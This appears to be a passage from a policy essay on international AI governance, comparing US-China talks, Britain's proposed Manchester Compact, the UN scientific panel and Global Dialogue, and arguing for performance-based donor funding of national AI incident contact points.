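| Manchester Compact | Between a host-state agreement and minimum duties | Proposed on 30 November for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency |
| UN scientific panel | A source of evidence for any of the five | Preliminary report published on 1 July |
| UN Global Dialogue | Minimum duties with assistance | Next session due on 3 and 4 May 2027 |

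The US-China agreement followed a summit in Washington. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments would discuss the risks and benefits of AI. They also agreed on a bilateral channel for AI incidents, but in the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), neither government defined an incident or promised to report one. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two need to make a habit of talking before a crisis comes.

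The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The channel could still be useful if an AI agent from one country broke into a system in the other, but Australia would not have learned about the Medicare breach through it.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails": humans could step in when AI goes wrong, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts could check how developers manage the risks, and AI would serve the public good. The AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

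The G20 is a promising place for the compact because it includes the United States, China, the EU and the African Union. But Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that Britain needs American and Chinese support. Britain is also seeking international agreement before it introduces its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the compact stays voluntary, Britain's AI Security Institute may still have no legal right to examine a model.

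The UN scientific panel gives governments evidence and must present its findings at each Global Dialogue, but it doesn't inspect companies. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, stresses that the panel needs both scientific independence and political legitimacy. He warns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that institutions lose authority when they fail to balance the two.

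The Dialogue has wide participation but few commitments so far. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries at the July meeting. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs saw views converging on AI's promise for development, the need to build capacity, the protection of human rights and children, and international cooperation. This convergence does not yet oblige any government to open a model to inspection.

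### A small core or everyone

Supporters of a small core can point to the UN's timetable. The General Assembly created the Dialogue in 2025. The Dialogue's new co-chairs must find "common understandings on priority areas" to feed into a UN review in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Governments might therefore have only a list of priorities after two years. The UN panel warned that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it, as reported in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

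A wide membership can also shift attention from safety to capacity-building and access. In the more than 1,500 written submissions received before the Dialogue, governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue*. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found very little in the July statements about which forum should stop AI development from threatening peace or security. Universal access to AI was a much more common theme.

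Small groups aren't always quick either. In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed a certification system and recommended that states agree on its structure within six months of a global summit, starting with a small group if necessary. More than three years later, no such system exists. The United States and China agreed at a single summit to talk, but agreeing to inspections would be much harder.

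The strongest case for a universal body is about consent. The G77 argues that AI governance will fail if only the technologically strongest countries shape it. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, is more specific. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), it calls for developing countries to help set safety approaches and evaluation frameworks, with rules that work together but need not be identical.

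Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, reports blunter criticism by two civil society coalitions from developing countries, which consider the emerging AI order illegitimate. In a joint statement quoted in CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*, they object to the dominance of "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations". A system run by the American and Chinese governments would do little to meet that objection.

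These groups don't all want the same thing. The G77 works with China, a host state, and some of its members are rich. The groups object mainly to others writing the rules. None of the three statements rejects inspection as such, and the South Centre wants developing countries to gain the ability to test and verify AI systems themselves.

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, for instance, a Kenyan university that wanted 20 H100 chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility. A coalition led by the United States and China would set the rules, although Kenya trains no frontier models. The university might reasonably ask who had agreed to this on its behalf. Supporters of the coalition could reply that Kenyans would also suffer if an uncontrolled system caused a catastrophe, and that waiting for everyone's consent could be more dangerous than acting without it.

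A seat at the UN alone doesn't give a poor country an equal voice. At preparatory talks in April 2026, developing countries used another *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) to ask for travel support so that they could take part. Joris de Mooij observes in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that the inclusiveness that makes the UN legitimate also makes agreement harder.

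A core group could begin without shutting everyone else out. Trager and colleagues want states without frontier developers to have seats on the certifying body's board. Members could also give outsiders the right to request an inspection and see the main findings. Brookings reports that in 2026 France involved Kenya, Egypt, India, Brazil and South Korea in AI talks among advanced economies that covered incident sharing. This is a modest precedent for wider consultation, though consultation is a much weaker right than being able to request an inspection.

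### Paying for results

It is unclear how much money would be available to help countries build AI capacity. The G77 wants governments to act on a report by the UN Secretary-General about voluntary ways to pay for capacity-building, but its statement gives no amounts. The South Centre supports a Global Fund on AI, which was still a proposal in July 2026. Burnham has offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise, but the British announcement includes no budget for helping them. It does include another £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defences and protection at home.

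Most of the easily identified assistance, such as workshops for officials and help with drafting strategies, has produced documents or training. Kenya's part in the joint tests was more practical. It is much less clear how much money donors have delivered for AI oversight, or how many inspectors work in developing countries because of it.

A donor could pay for performance instead of documents. Suppose it has US$1 million for a country's incident contact point. Under a document-based contract, it might pay the full amount once the government had published a procedure and trained 50 officials, even if consultants wrote the procedure and the officials never handled a report.

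Under a performance-based contract, the donor could pay US$600,000 in advance for salaries and equipment. An independent tester would send 20 realistic reports at unexpected times over a year, some in local languages. The donor would pay US$20,000 for each report that reached the right official within a day, so a country that handled 12 correctly would get another US$240,000.

Paying for each success is fairer than setting a pass mark, because 20 tests are a small sample. If the donor paid the remaining US$400,000 only when at least 16 tests succeeded, a contact point that handles 80 percent of reports correctly in the long run would fail about 37 percent of the time by chance. One that handles 70 percent correctly would pass about 24 percent of the time.

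The advance payment matters because a country with no staff can't perform well enough to earn any money. Without it, the donor would give the most to the governments that needed help least. The tester should also be independent of both the government, which wants the payment, and the donor, which wants a success to report.

Performance payments can distort priorities too. Officials might answer test reports quickly but neglect investigations that take longer, so the tester should occasionally follow a real complaint to see whether anyone corrected the fault. Donors could also test inspection skills by giving officials a model with a known fault and paying more if they find it. A team of five could take such a test long before it is ready to inspect a frontier developer.
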